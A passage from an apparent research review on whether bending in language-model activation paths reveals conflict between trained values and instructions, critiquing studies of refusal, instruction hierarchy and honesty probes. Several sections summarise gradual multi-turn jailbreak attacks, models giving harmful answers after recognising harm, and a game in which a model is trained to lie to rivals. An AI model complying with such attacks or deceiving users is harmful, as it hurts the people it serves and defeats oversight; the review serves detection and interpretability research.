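The researchers also reweighted the data so that the five types had similar changes in curvature. The amount of bending therefore doesn't determine the effect. Two pushes can change the angle equally, but only the one along the text's own path changes the model's uncertainty predictably. A detector that reports only an angle has a problem because it discards the direction of the push.

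However, a push within that plane changes not only the angle but also the lengths of the steps and the vector's distance from its earlier positions. The entropy may respond to where the vector ends up rather than to how sharply the path turned. In Pythia's late layers the relationship was reversed, so more bending went with less entropy. The pushes there also disrupted the ranking of possible next tokens, and King and colleagues consider the reversal hard to interpret.

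In a third experiment, the researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and added a penalty for bending:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average turning angle.

They applied the penalty at layers 7 and 8 of 12 and raised λ gradually from 0 to 0.01. Compared with ordinary training, this produced straighter paths and slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets. Reversing the sign of the penalty bent the paths more sharply and raised entropy on two of the three. Neither version noticeably affected how well the models predicted text.

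The effects were small, and the researchers measured entropy only on sentences where both penalties had changed the curvature in the intended direction. This selection is sensible for studying what happens when curvature changes, but it may overstate the penalties' effect on text in general.

### Uncertainty is not conflict

Even if a bend indicates uncertainty, it may not indicate conflict, because entropy depends only on how the probabilities are spread, not on what the possible tokens mean. If a model gives "happy" and "glad" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, although both words lead to much the same reply. The entropy is also 1 bit if the model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, although those replies are incompatible. King and colleagues make a similar point by comparing the pair "happy" and "glad" with the pair "happy" and "expired".

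Conflict can also occur with almost no output entropy. A refusal and a compliant reply might both begin with "I", or the competitor might lead in the middle layers but lose its support by the last one. A bend that tracked output entropy perfectly would miss both cases.

These experiments also did not test a conflict between a trained value and an instruction. GPT-2 XL and Pythia have not had assistant training, and the texts were ordinary passages and sentences.

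Some bends are unrelated to uncertainty. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) compares each word's vector with an extrapolation from the words just before it. Some easily predicted words still land far from the extrapolated position, and routine connectives such as "and", "as" and "that" are especially common among them. These words begin a new clause, which sends the path in a new direction.

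A long, tactful refusal might say that the user has a point, but that the plan could hurt someone, and that there is a safer option. Its token path may turn at each connective, and a blunt refusal has fewer places to turn. If the tactful reply has the more sharply bent path, the cause may be its grammar rather than a stronger inclination to comply. Researchers could check this by comparing the two paths at the same connective, or by having the model read both kinds of refusal as quoted text instead of generating them.

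### Training a classifier on the steps

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested whether simple measures of a path could distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones in *Truth as a Trajectory*. They attached each possible answer to its question, ran the text through the model and followed every token's activations through the layers. They then calculated each path's step length, changes in step length, two kinds of curvature and total length. They also used the known answers to look for rules that would separate correct answers from incorrect ones, which made the test lenient for each measure.

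None of the measures worked consistently. In Llama 3.1 8B, step length did best, but it beat the model's own accuracy on only some datasets. Results varied even more in Qwen2.5 14B. Using only the answer's tokens, using only the last token, and averaging over tokens each made performance worse.

Both of the researchers' curvature measures have problems. Their "directional curvature" is the cosine of the turning angle, so it is highest for a straight path, although they describe high values as abrupt turns. Their other measure divides acceleration by speed squared, so it counts speeding up along a straight line as curvature. The first problem probably makes little difference, since they were looking for any pattern that separated right answers from wrong ones. The second means that even if the measure had separated them, this would not have shown that bending was responsible.

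The researchers then trained an LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time, instead of using fixed formulas. Its input was the full list of layer steps, with their directions, for every token. After training on difficult science questions from the ARC-Challenge dataset, it averaged 79.3 percent accuracy on eight other datasets, compared with 70.5 percent for a linear probe on the middle layer. A similar classifier that ignored the order of the steps averaged 73.2 percent.

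This is fairly good evidence that the sequence of steps contains information that a single angle or length leaves out. It is weaker evidence for using steps instead of the activations themselves, because an LSTM that read the activations did better after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6 percent) but worse after training on OpenBookQA (69.9 percent, against 76.8 for steps).

The classifier trained on science questions scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, while the one trained on BoolQ itself scored 85.1 percent. Damirchi and colleagues don't explain this. A classifier can sometimes transfer well to an easier dataset, but beating one trained on that dataset by 12 points is odd. The wording or formatting of the possible answers may have helped.

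The same method also did well at recognising toxic text. On ToxiGen, a test designed to defeat classifiers that look for offensive keywords, it scored 84.2 percent with Llama, compared with 79.6 percent for a linear probe. So a classifier trained on steps can detect more than factual correctness, and might learn to recognise conflict.

Training the classifier would require labelled examples of conflict, which a measure of bending was meant to avoid. The classifier could also learn the wrong difference between the groups, as a probe can. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the features their LSTM uses remain implicit, so we couldn't tell from a high score whether the path had turned toward a competitor.

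### The missing direct test

A direct test would take prompts independently labelled as containing a conflict between a trained value and an instruction, and compare the curvature of their activation paths with that of matched prompts without a conflict. Searches of the preprint literature have found no such experiment. One may still exist, because the searches did not cover blogs and forums, where some research of this kind first appears.

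The closest experiment is in *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), by Ruddell of the company SnailSafe.ai. Ruddell gave models the problem 2 + 3 × 6 under two prompts. One guided the model to the correct answer, 20, and the other told it to add first, which gives 30. While the model wrote its answer, Ruddell tracked the "relative acceleration" of its hidden states, the vectors that make up the token path.

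| Model | Guided to 20 | Told to add first | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 2.31 | 156.54 | 67.72 |
| Mistral-7B, base model | 111.34 | 144.42 | 1.30 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on chat | 2.26 | 2.22 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on mathematics | 105.38 | 113.98 | 1.08 |

Ruddell interprets the jump in Phi-3 as learned arithmetic resisting the instruction, and the small ratios in Mistral as a lack of such resistance. But Phi-3's curvature under the wrong instruction is close to base Mistral's with either prompt. The unusual result is Phi-3's low curvature when it calculates correctly, which the ratios don't show. The comparison is also between an assistant model and a base model, so it is hard to attribute the difference to their designs.

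The study concludes that pretraining determines the signal and that light fine-tuning cannot create or remove it. But fine-tuning Mistral on chat lowered both of its curvature values by a factor of about fifty, although their ratio hardly changed. The measure evidently depends on something that fine-tuning can easily alter, perhaps the length or format of the text the model writes. The study fine-tuned only Mistral, so it can't show whether the jump in Phi-3 would remain after fine-tuning.

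Ruddell supplies the exact formula only on request. Without it, readers can't tell whether the path turned or its steps just got longer. The two prompts also lead the model to write different text, and different words alone can produce a jump on a token path.

In a second problem, the model must take 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps taken so far. Ruddell counts 36 as correct, but a misleading prompt that redefines "step" to include reading the problem leads the model to 48. When Phi-3 always chose the most probable token, the signal rose 57 tokens before the model committed to 48, which Ruddell presents as time for a monitor to intervene. With random sampling, the signal appeared in only 17 of 50 runs.

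It is also debatable whether 48 is a mistake, since it follows from the definition in the prompt. The answer 36 depends on counting "start with 8" as a step, and someone who counted only the doubling and the subtraction would get 24. The sum is a better test because it has one correct answer under the usual rules. Even in the sum, though, the instruction conflicts with knowledge of arithmetic, much as a request for a false fact about helium conflicts with knowledge of helium. The study did not test whether honesty played any part.

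Other experiments have studied labelled moral conflicts without measuring bending. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) used linear probes to study dilemmas between two moral foundations, which are broad concerns such as care or loyalty. The direction that identified a dilemma overlapped more with the directions for its own two foundations than with those for unrelated ones (0.118 against 0.044). But about 88 percent of the dilemma direction lay outside the plane spanned by its two founda­tion directions. That remainder might represent the conflict itself, as the study proposes, or the way people write about dilemmas, which often involves longer scenarios and words such as "but" and "unless".

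*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) trained separate probes for different ethical frameworks. When the probes disagreed about a case, the model tended to behave less consistently and have higher entropy. This resembles the idea of two responses that both have support, but the probes relied partly on surface features of the text, so their disagreement could reflect unusual wording.

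*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the conflict directly by adding a rival belief to the model's hidden states, for example "New York" where the model would answer "Paris", while leaving the prompt unchanged. The researchers report that this made the model defer more to an instruction about whose answer should take priority, and infer that the model uses the conflict to regulate its behaviour. A simpler explanation is that an instruction to prefer the user's answer had already brought the model closer to "New York", so adding the rival belief at the same strength was more likely to change its answer. Comparing cases where the model favoured "Paris" by the same margin beforehand would help to separate these explanations.

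Some path measures don't record a bend toward a competitor. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks prompts' positions along a learned direction for harm through the layers, and a path could move steadily in that direction without bending. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) measures the angle between successive changes from one conversation turn to the next, but it studies reasoning over several turns rather than a conflict of values.

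Most of the materials for a first direct test therefore exist. A researcher could take the labelled dilemmas, add an instruction that favours one side, and calculate turning angles and step lengths separately at the last token of each prompt. It would be harder to write controls of similar length, vocabulary and difficulty that support only one response.

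## Harmful requests and conflicting instructions

A refusal is many tokens long and can share several of them with a compliant reply, so the answer margin is harder to apply here than in a choice between "B" and "C". The ten example refusals in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) begin with wording like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist". Their seventh token is "cannot" in five cases, "can" in four and "don" in one. The "can" was presumably the start of "can't", but a logit-lens reading for that token would show only "can", which could also begin an offer of help.

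One remedy is to compare groups of words. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, list tokens that typically begin refusals and tokens that typically begin compliant replies, and calculate at each layer

refusal score = log(total probability of refusal tokens) − log(total probability of compliance tokens).

If two refusal tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, and two compliance tokens have 0.06 and 0.04, the score is ln(0.50/0.10), or 1.61. This is the answer margin with a set of tokens on each side. It still covers only the next token, and it depends on which words are counted as refusal or compliance.

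The other remedy is to label the finished reply. *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection* (2026) does this for conflicts between a user and the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the conversation. A reply counts as "drift" if the user adds a demand that the system prompt doesn't contain and the reply then violates the system prompt. Such labels work for replies of any length, but a reply that follows the system prompt gets the same label whether or not the model came close to violating it. A probe trained on these labels therefore learns to predict the outcome rather than how close the model came to the opposite one.

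### Which instruction wins

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, trained probes to predict which of two incompatible instructions Llama 3.1 8B would follow. In one prompt about why Star Wars is so popular, the system prompt required at least ten sentences and the user asked for fewer than five. Other conflicts concerned the reply's language, word count or use of a keyword. Three further versions put both instructions in the user's message and attributed them to a CEO and an intern, to *Nature* and a personal blog, or to a majority and a minority of people.

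The probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They predicted whether the model would follow the higher-ranking instruction, the lower-ranking one, or neither. Performance rose steeply through the early layers and levelled off near layer 10 of 32. The ROC AUC was above 0.89 for every type of conflict, and Zeng concludes that the model forms its decision early.

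The 0.89 is less impressive than it looks, because Zeng pooled the scores for three classes of unequal size. Suppose the outcomes split 85, 10 and 5 percent. A probe that ignored the activations and gave every prompt those three probabilities would score 0.90. Zeng's probes did improve from layer to layer, which a fixed guess can't do, so the activations add something, but we can't tell how much from the pooled score.

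Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, used a fairer test. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as JSON versus plain English, and trained probes on equal numbers of cases where the model followed the system prompt and where it followed the user. Their best probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, where chance is 0.50. But a classifier without access to activations reached 0.80 using only which pair of instructions was in the prompt, how each was worded, and which one came from the system prompt and which from the user.

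The 0.80 figure probably understates how well the prompt alone predicts which instruction the model follows. The classifier adds up a separate weight for each feature, so it can't learn rules that depend on two features together. For example, if the model always prefers English to Spanish, it follows the system prompt only when that prompt asks for English. A single weight for which instruction is in the system prompt can't capture such preferences across 41 pairs, each with its own favourite. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from recognising the model's favourite format rather than from anything like a decision about authority.

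Zeng also compared the directions that the probes had learned. The directions for the three social conflicts were similar to one another, while the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly at right angles to them. Zeng takes this to mean that the model represents the two kinds of conflict separately. But the social conflicts all put both instructions in one message, which could explain the similarity. Different directions also don't necessarily mean different representations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three standard kinds of probe to the same data, with accuracies of 0.81, 0.92 and 0.97, and the average cosines between their directions were only 0.02 to 0.30.

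Training a probe on one kind of conflict and testing it on another is more informative. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this with different categories of instruction, average balanced accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.68 within a category to chance (0.50) across categories. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it fell from 0.65 to 0.56. A probe that had found a general signal of conflict, or of respect for the system prompt, should have transferred better.

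The order of the instructions also matters. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) reports that when two conflicting lines appear in the same message, 72 to 95 percent of the replies that comply with either line comply with the first. A system prompt normally comes first, so a probe for authority may partly measure order.

Zeng's second experiment comes closer to measuring competition. For each instruction, it adds up how much the tokens, acting through attention, raise or lower the logit of the model's first output token. One instruction raised the logit and the other lowered it in 25.61 percent of system–user prompts and 16.42 percent of prompts that set a majority against a minority. Response competition predicts roughly this pattern. However, replies of four and ten sentences could both begin with "Star", so lowering the logit of "Star" doesn't mean favoring the length the other instruction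 asks for.

The study's count of which instruction wins when the two conflict is less reliable, because Zeng divides each instruction's contribution by the sum of both, which can be negative. If the system prompt adds 1 to the token's logit and the user's instruction subtracts 3, the sum is −2 and their shares are −0.5 and 1.5, so the instruction that opposed the token appears to have won. The percentages of opposed pairs don't have this problem, because dividing by a negative sum flips both signs and they remain opposite.

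Replies are a poor guide to these conflicts. *Position, Role or Label?* found that at most 2.92 percent of the replies that followed one side mentioned the conflict or hedged. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b commented on the conflict in 0.3 percent of its replies and Gemma 3 27B in 34.3 percent. Gemma commented most often, yet it was about as likely to follow an instruction in the system prompt as one placed first in the user's message.

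### Early prediction and a late struggle

The winning answer can be predictable from layer 10 even if the competition between answers continues in layers 11 to 32. Suppose every prompt of a certain type produces answer margins of 0, −1.5, −2, 0.5 and 3 at layers 1 to 5. A probe that recognises the type at layer 1 will predict the winner perfectly, although the competitor leads at layers 2 and 3. If the model always chooses the most probable token, the prompt alone determines the reply, so prediction from an early layer is always possible in principle.

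Early probes may misclassify the prompts that matter most for studying conflict. A probe can score well by sorting the easy cases correctly and guessing on those where the two sides are evenly matched. Balp-Straffon and colleagues fitted three kinds of probe to Llama, and these worked best at layers 14, 20 and 26, which suggests that the outcome becomes easier to read at layers well beyond 10. Researchers could check whether prompts that only a late-layer probe classifies correctly also have higher change-of-mind scores.

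A direction that predicts the outcome of a conflict may not be one the model uses to decide it. For four of their 41 conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues added various directions to Llama's activations at layer 12. Adding the average of four probes, one per conflict, raised the rate at which Llama followed the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent. Adding the direction that best separated the outcomes raised it to only 16 percent. Early prediction of the outcome is evidence against a struggle that stays undecided until the last few layers, but it is compatible with a struggle that usually ends the same way.

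These conflicts all concern format, wording or style. A model that writes five sentences when the developer wanted ten has overridden an instruction, but no value such as honesty or avoiding harm is at stake, so harmful requests are a better test of values.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Models seem to recognise that a request is harmful and favour a refusal in separate steps. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters, with the assistants trained from them. Probes could distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and assistant training did not consistently improve this. But in all 18 pairs, the assistant's MLPs raised the refusal score for harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, by more than the base model's did. The final quarter of the layers supplied 23 percent of the MLPs' upward contributions to the score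 in the typical base model and 64 percent in the typical assistant.

The late rise in the refusal score is better evidence of a conflict of values than a signal of harm in the activations, because it grows with the training meant to instil the value. A signal of harm alone isn't evidence that a model is inclined to refuse, since a base model can recognise harm without any trained tendency to refuse. Weng and colleagues also checked that the MLPs weren't simply boosting all words more strongly. In the assistants, the MLPs boosted refusal words about four times as much as comparable lists of other words.

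*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied models that save computing time by skipping some layers for some tokens. In a 32-layer version of Llama 3 8B, a probe at layer 16 distinguished harmful from harmless requests with a ROC AUC of 0.946. Yet of 200 harmful requests, 62 had a positive harm reading at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Changing whether a single later layer ran altered the outcome for seven combinations of prompt and layer and left 170 refusals unchanged. Later layers can therefore decide the outcome after a probe can detect harm, but a single layer rarely does.

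Cases like these 62 may be less common in ordinary models. On one set of harmful requests, unmodified Llama gave harmful answers 8 percent of the time and a layer-skipping version did so 42 percent of the time, so skipping layers may have weakened the link between recognition and refusal. The 62 cases also don't show that the model was torn between answering and refusing. It would also need to have had some tendency to refuse, which a harm probe doesn't measure.

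Weng and colleagues measured models' recognition of harm and support for refusal, and found more than one pattern behind harmful answers. For some groups of disguised requests, both were weak. For others, recognition was stronger but support for refusal was still low. These are group averages, so they may hide individual cases in which a model nearly refused, but they suggest that many harmful answers involve little conflict between answering and refusing. Harmless requests that models wrongly refused had higher readings for harm, and usually for refusal, than harmless requests they answered.

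The two steps also create a problem for measures of bending. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the change in activations that accompanied refusal was always within 6 degrees of a right angle to the direction for harm (absolute cosine at most 0.10). *HARC* (2026) compares the directions for harm and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and finds them closest near layer 12 and furthest apart in layers 20 to 28. The two papers define refusal differently, which may be why the first finds a wide angle at every layer and the second mainly in the late ones.

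Suppose a layer path moves one unit along the harm direction and then one unit along a refusal direction at right angles to it. The path turns by 90 degrees, even though the model never moved toward complying. A matched harmless prompt produces neither step, so a researcher comparing the two could mistake the extra bend for conflict. A better control is a harmful request that the model refuses under every wording. If the paths for refusals under heavy pressure bend no more than the path for this control, the bend probably comes from the change of task between layers, from representing harm to refusing.

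Opposing effects on the refusal score look more like a conflict. For harmful prompts relative to harmless ones, the MLPs in some layers raise the score and those in others lower it. The total decrease was 0.78 times the total increase in base models and 0.32 times in the assistants. If these effects were the two sides of a conflict, assistant training would have reduced the conflict. But logit-lens readings also shift between layers for reasons unrelated to the prompt, and averages over many prompts can't show whether the effects oppose each other within a single prompt. The same ratio for single prompts would be more useful, especially if it rose as the user applied more pressure.

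### Where refusal builds up in the text

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, mapped refusal across tokens as well as layers. They paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They then copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and checked whether the model refused the harmless request. They repeated this for each token and each group of three layers, and combined the maps for 40 pairs.

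Copying the activations of the harmful word worked from the early layers on. Copying those of the next token did little in the early layers and had its strongest effect in the middle ones. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly returned at the last token of the prompt. A larger comparison used 160 pairs and copied one token's activations at a time into Llama 3.2 3B. The refusal rate peaked at more than 60 percent for the token just after the harmful word and at about 30 percent for the last token.

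A researcher who follows only the last token's path through the layers may therefore miss the position that most strongly causes refusal. It is less clear whether the refusal is produced at that position. The token after "bomb" carries information about the bomb, and once that information is copied into the cake prompt, later layers may compute a refusal from it. Hu, Wang and colleagues describe the middle layers as constructing a refusal, but the experiment can't distinguish this from passing on a recognition of harm. Copying from a harmless question about bombs would help distinguish the two.

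The paper calls this pattern a "refusal trajectory", although it maps where copying works and is not a path whose curvature can be measured. The pattern was useful for detecting harmful requests. A classifier that read the middle layers at every token, trained mostly on ordinary harmful and harmless requests, flagged at least 85 percent of the harmful requests in every set tested, at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 10 percent of deliberately tricky harmless prompts. The classifier used the strongest local signal in each prompt. When the researchers averaged over tokens instead, which can hide a brief signal of refusal, detection of one kind of disguised request in Llama fell from 100 percent to zero. Averaging can also hide a single sharp turn in a trajectory.

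The timing is different in models that reason in writing before they answer. In six Qwen models, Weng and colleagues found that the request's harmfulness stayed detectable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs' total contribution toward refusal stayed weak until just before the answer, when it jumped to a median of 16.8, compared with 13.9 with reasoning switched off.

That jump isn't good evidence that the model postpones its decision. The refusal score counts words that usually open a refusal, and "sorry" is an unlikely next word in the middle of an argument even if the model has already decided to refuse. On multiple-choice questions, Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping the reasoning at each stage and asking for an answer. The same method could show whether support for refusal grows during the reasoning or only becomes visible at the end.

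### Paths over the turns of a conversation

Some users begin with innocent questions and move gradually toward a harmful request that the model should refuse. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, took one activation vector per user turn from a middle or late layer and measured how far it moved between turns. A classifier given only the current vector detected 76.2 percent of the attacks in a set of synthetic conversations. Adding five measures of movement raised this to 93.8 percent, with false alarms on 3.5 percent of harmless conversations.

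The five measures are the latest step length, the change in step length, the average step length, the total path length and the cosine between successive vectors. None of them measures a turn, since even the cosine compares two positions rather than two steps. Kulkarni reports that only the size of the movement carried a consistent signal, not its direction. This is very different from a hand drifting toward a rejected answer, where the movement has a particular direction.

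Conversation length may explain part of the result. Kulkarni removed the turn number from the classifier because it revealed the conversation's length. But total path length divided by average step length equals the number of steps, so the classifier could still recover the turn number from the remaining measures.

The classifier trained only on synthetic conversations had a false alarm rate of 99.1 percent on real chats. Training on a mixture that included real chats reduced the rate to between 2 and 4 percent on a mixed test set, where the classifier detected 85 to 89 percent of attacks. Among the real chats, it detected only 47 to 71 percent of attacks. Without the activations, the five measures still caught most attacks in the mixed set, but they also flagged 57 to 74 percent of harmless conversations. Harmless chats can also range widely because real users change the subject, for example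 from holiday plans to a broken bicycle.

Kulkarni leaves topic-matched controls to future work. The labels also describe what the user does, so an attack that the model would easily refuse gets the same label as one that nearly succeeds. The study therefore measures how the conversation moves in the model's representations and offers no evidence about conflict inside the model.

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, studied the model's own behaviour more directly by predicting whether an attack would succeed. They generated 7,525 gradual attacks on four models and turned each message into a vector with a separate text encoder, without using the models' activations. Measures of the paths formed by these vectors predicted success with a ROC AUC of 0.991.

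Nearly all of this came from conversation length. A failed attack always ran for the full eight turns, while a successful one stopped after 3.3 turns on average. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns, and cut each to its first six, the ROC AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With the first two turns, it was 0.61. Some signal remains, but the six-turn version still includes the successful reply when an attack succeeded on turn six, so the two-turn figure is the safer guide to early warning.

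An encoder based on simple word counts did about as well as a large neural one, so text alone can produce a modest path signal. An activation path would have to predict more than the same measure applied to the text before anyone could attribute the difference to the model's internal state.

A small exploratory analysis of 26 long dialogues with Llama 3.1 70B directly examined how a model stops following an instruction. In 14 dialogues the instruction was never to use contractions, and the other 12 concerned safety. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 of the 26 dialogues. In 20 of those 21, its activations changed abruptly instead of drifting, most often around turn 10. This resembles the abrupt changes of mind seen in mouse paths more than a gradual pull.

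However, the analysis sampled activations only every five turns, so a steady change over turns 6 to 9 would also look like a jump at turn 10. Once the model has written "don't", that word becomes part of the conversation and may itself change the activations. The jump could therefore be an effect of the violation rather than a sign of conflict before it. A reading at turn 5 predicted eventual failure with 71.4 percent accuracy, which would be 10 of the 14 dialogues about contractions. Nine of the 14 ended in a violation, so predicting failure every time would have been right almost as often. All 12 safety dialogues ended in violations, so the analysis could not compare them with safety dialogues in which the model successfully resisted.

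## Testing whether the signal means conflict

Suppose a researcher finds that a model's layer path turns more sharply when the user insists that hydrogen has two protons than when the user agrees that the answer is helium. Most of the problems in the earlier experiments could still explain the difference. An evaluator can check for them with six tests, starting with those that need only stored activations, then moving to those that need new prompts or interventions.

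Before running the tests, the evaluator should choose the measure, the token and the layers using a separate set of prompts. Three measures at two tokens and 30 layers allow 180 comparisons, and about nine of them would have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if conflict had no effect.

### Rival explanations

Five simpler explanations each suggest a comparison that could count against conflict:

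| Rival explanation | What to compare | Result against the conflict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Prompts with equal entropy, spread over two rival answers or over many | The paths bend equally |
| Small final margin | Conflict and control prompts that end with the same margin | The difference disappears |
| Rare wording | The user's objection and an equally surprising remark that supports no option | The paths bend equally |
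| Length | Prompts and replies with the same number of tokens | The difference disappears |
| Step length | Turning angles and step lengths, reported separately | Only the step lengths differ |

Matching on entropy or the final margin removes some of the effect of conflict, because conflict usually raises uncertainty too. If the difference in bending disappears after matching, the model may still have been in conflict, but the bend adds no information beyond the final probabilities. The best evidence for the conflict reading comes from prompts where the model gives helium the same final probability with and without the objection, but reaches it by a different path.

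Reply length can reverse a result. In a random walk, the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the path length grows in proportion to the number of steps. Directness, the ratio of distance to path length, is therefore about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. A long reply has a less direct token path than a short one even if the model wrote both in the same way.

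Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, measured directness while models worked through programming, mathematics and logic problems. In six models trained to reason, paths were less direct on harder programming problems (median correlation −0.73). But harder problems also led to longer text. After Gjølbye and colleagues subtracted the directness predicted by length alone, the correlation became +0.41. The corrected correlation was much smaller for mathematics (+0.05), and its size depended on the correction method. An evaluator should therefore try several methods and also compare replies of equal length.

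To control for rare wording, the evaluator can follow King and colleagues, who predicted entropy from token frequency and then measured how much adding curvature improved the prediction. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* recommends a stricter comparison, between texts that are equally surprising word by word but disrupt the trajectory to different degrees.

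### Added value

The next test is whether the path measure predicts anything that measures that need less compute don't. This requires an outcome that doesn't depend on the path, such as whether the model keeps its answer under a little more pressure. The researcher collects prompts where the model holds to the correct answer, adds one more sentence of insistence to each, and records which answers change.

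A baseline classifier then predicts the outcome from the five rival measures and the score of a linear probe. If adding the path measure doesn't improve its predictions on new questions, there is no reason to attribute the bend to conflict rather than plain uncertainty. All wordings of a question have to be in the same split, because a classifier trained on one wording of the helium question can do well on another by recognising helium.

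Whole paths can carry information that a simple probe misses. Besides the classifier that used every token, Damirchi and colleagues trained one that used only the last token's steps through the layers. After training on ARC-Challenge, it averaged 73.7 percent on other datasets, compared with 70.5 percent for a linear probe. After training on an easier set of science questions, it averaged 76.1 percent, compared with 71.0 percent for the probe. But the probe used only one middle layer while the classifier used all of them, so a probe with access to every layer would be a fairer comparison.

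Gjølbye and colleagues offer some evidence that the shape of a path captures something a probe doesn't. On programming problems, the corrected link between difficulty and directness was much stronger in reasoning models than in matched ordinary models, while linear probes for difficulty showed no such advantage for the reasoning models. However, this comparison concerns difficulty, not conflict, and doesn't test whether adding path shape to a probe improves predictions.

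The test also needs many questions. *Trajectory Dynamics* analyzes 24 sentences that lead readers to a wrong first interpretation. The path measure contributed less once each sentence had its own baseline, and 24 sentences were too few to separate the path's effect from those of the sentences' other quirks. The regressions by Hu and colleagues on 19 animals have the same weakness.

### Single paths without repeated trials

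The same prompt always gives the same layer path, so the nearest substitute for a repeated trial is to reword the prompt. For each question, the researcher can write ten versions of the conflict prompt and ten matched controls, vary the order of the options, and plot each path's score instead of the mean.

Ten wordings are not ten independent trials. If scores for different wordings of a question have a correlation of ρ, then n wordings carry about as much information as

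n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With ten wordings and a correlation of 0.8, that is 10/8.2, or 1.2. A study with 30 questions and 300 prompts would have the statistical weight of about 37 questions. More questions are therefore worth much more than more wordings, although the wordings are still useful for finding out whether a bend is stable.

When a model reasons in writing, random sampling produces different runs from the same prompt. Gjølbye and colleagues sampled five runs per problem, and 30 for one model to check stability. They averaged the runs for each problem, which suits a study of difficulty, but a study of conflict should keep the runs separate so that averaging doesn't hide a few reversals.

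Conflict could produce either a slight bend on every path or a large reversal on a few. But conflict is a doubtful explanation if reversals are equally common among the controls or depend on incidental details of the prompt. For example, if the path reverses only when hydrogen is option A, the cause is probably a bias toward the letter A. If only one wording in ten produces a reversal, the researcher shouldn't describe the model as conflicted about the question in general.

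### The direction of the bend

A bend supports the conflict reading only if it goes toward the answer that the researcher named in advance. With the helium question, the user can suggest each of the three wrong answers in turn. The researcher then measures how far each suggestion moves the margin toward each wrong answer in the layers where the extra bending occurs, and subtracts the effect of merely mentioning the letter. Competition predicts results like these invented ones:

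| User suggests | Shift toward lithium | Shift toward hydrogen | Shift toward neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hydrogen | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Neon | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

If the shifts in each row were about equal, the user's objection would be making the model less sure of helium in general. A bend in the path at layer 12 with no change in the margin until layer 20 would also count against the conflict reading, since the bend and the pull toward hydrogen would then be separate events.

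For a refusal, the researcher has to learn the direction from examples, and the result can be badly wrong. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model should tell an ally whether a flag is 0 or 1 and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true answer and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials could be detecting either. In a Gemma model that had learned the game through rewards, such a probe had a ROC AUC of 0.006 for truth on the rival trials, which means it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

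An honesty probe trained on ordinary questions would have the same ambiguity, because the honest answer to an ordinary question is also the one the user wants. When the user asks for the false answer, hydrogen, the probe's reading might fall across the layers. A researcher could interpret that fall as a pull toward the falsehood, but the probe might only be detecting which answer the user requested. The training examples should therefore include requests for false answers, with honest and dishonest replies to each.

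### Weakening one side

To test causation, a researcher can change the conflict inside the model and check whether the path straightens. In the helium example, they could replace the activations at the user's word "hydrogen" with those from a neutral prompt. This is better than intervening at the last token, which would move a point on the measured path and so change its shape directly. A change at the earlier token affects the path only through the model's own processing.

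If the signal means conflict, removing the support for either hydrogen or helium should straighten the path, because only one side remains, even though the two removals have opposite effects on the answer. A measure of honesty or compliance would rise under one removal and fall under the other. The interventions have to be strong enough, because if helium is ahead, weakening it slightly brings the two answers closer together and may sharpen the conflict. The researcher should therefore weaken each side in steps and plot the curvature at each step.

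The comparison also needs a control, an irrelevant change of equal size that should not affect the curvature. A random vector of the same length is too weak a control, since King and colleagues found that changes in curvature from random pushes did not reliably affect entropy. A better control would remove something else the user said that the model uses, such as a request for a short answer. If that straightens the path just as much, the curvature reflects how demanding the prompt is, whether or not its demands conflict.

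Gjølbye and colleagues ran a test of this kind for difficulty. They changed activations along the direction their linear probes used to read difficulty, but the shape of the path did not track the size of the intervention. Evidently, a path measure can correlate with a property without responding to changes along the direction a probe uses to read it.

### New topics, models and kinds of conflict

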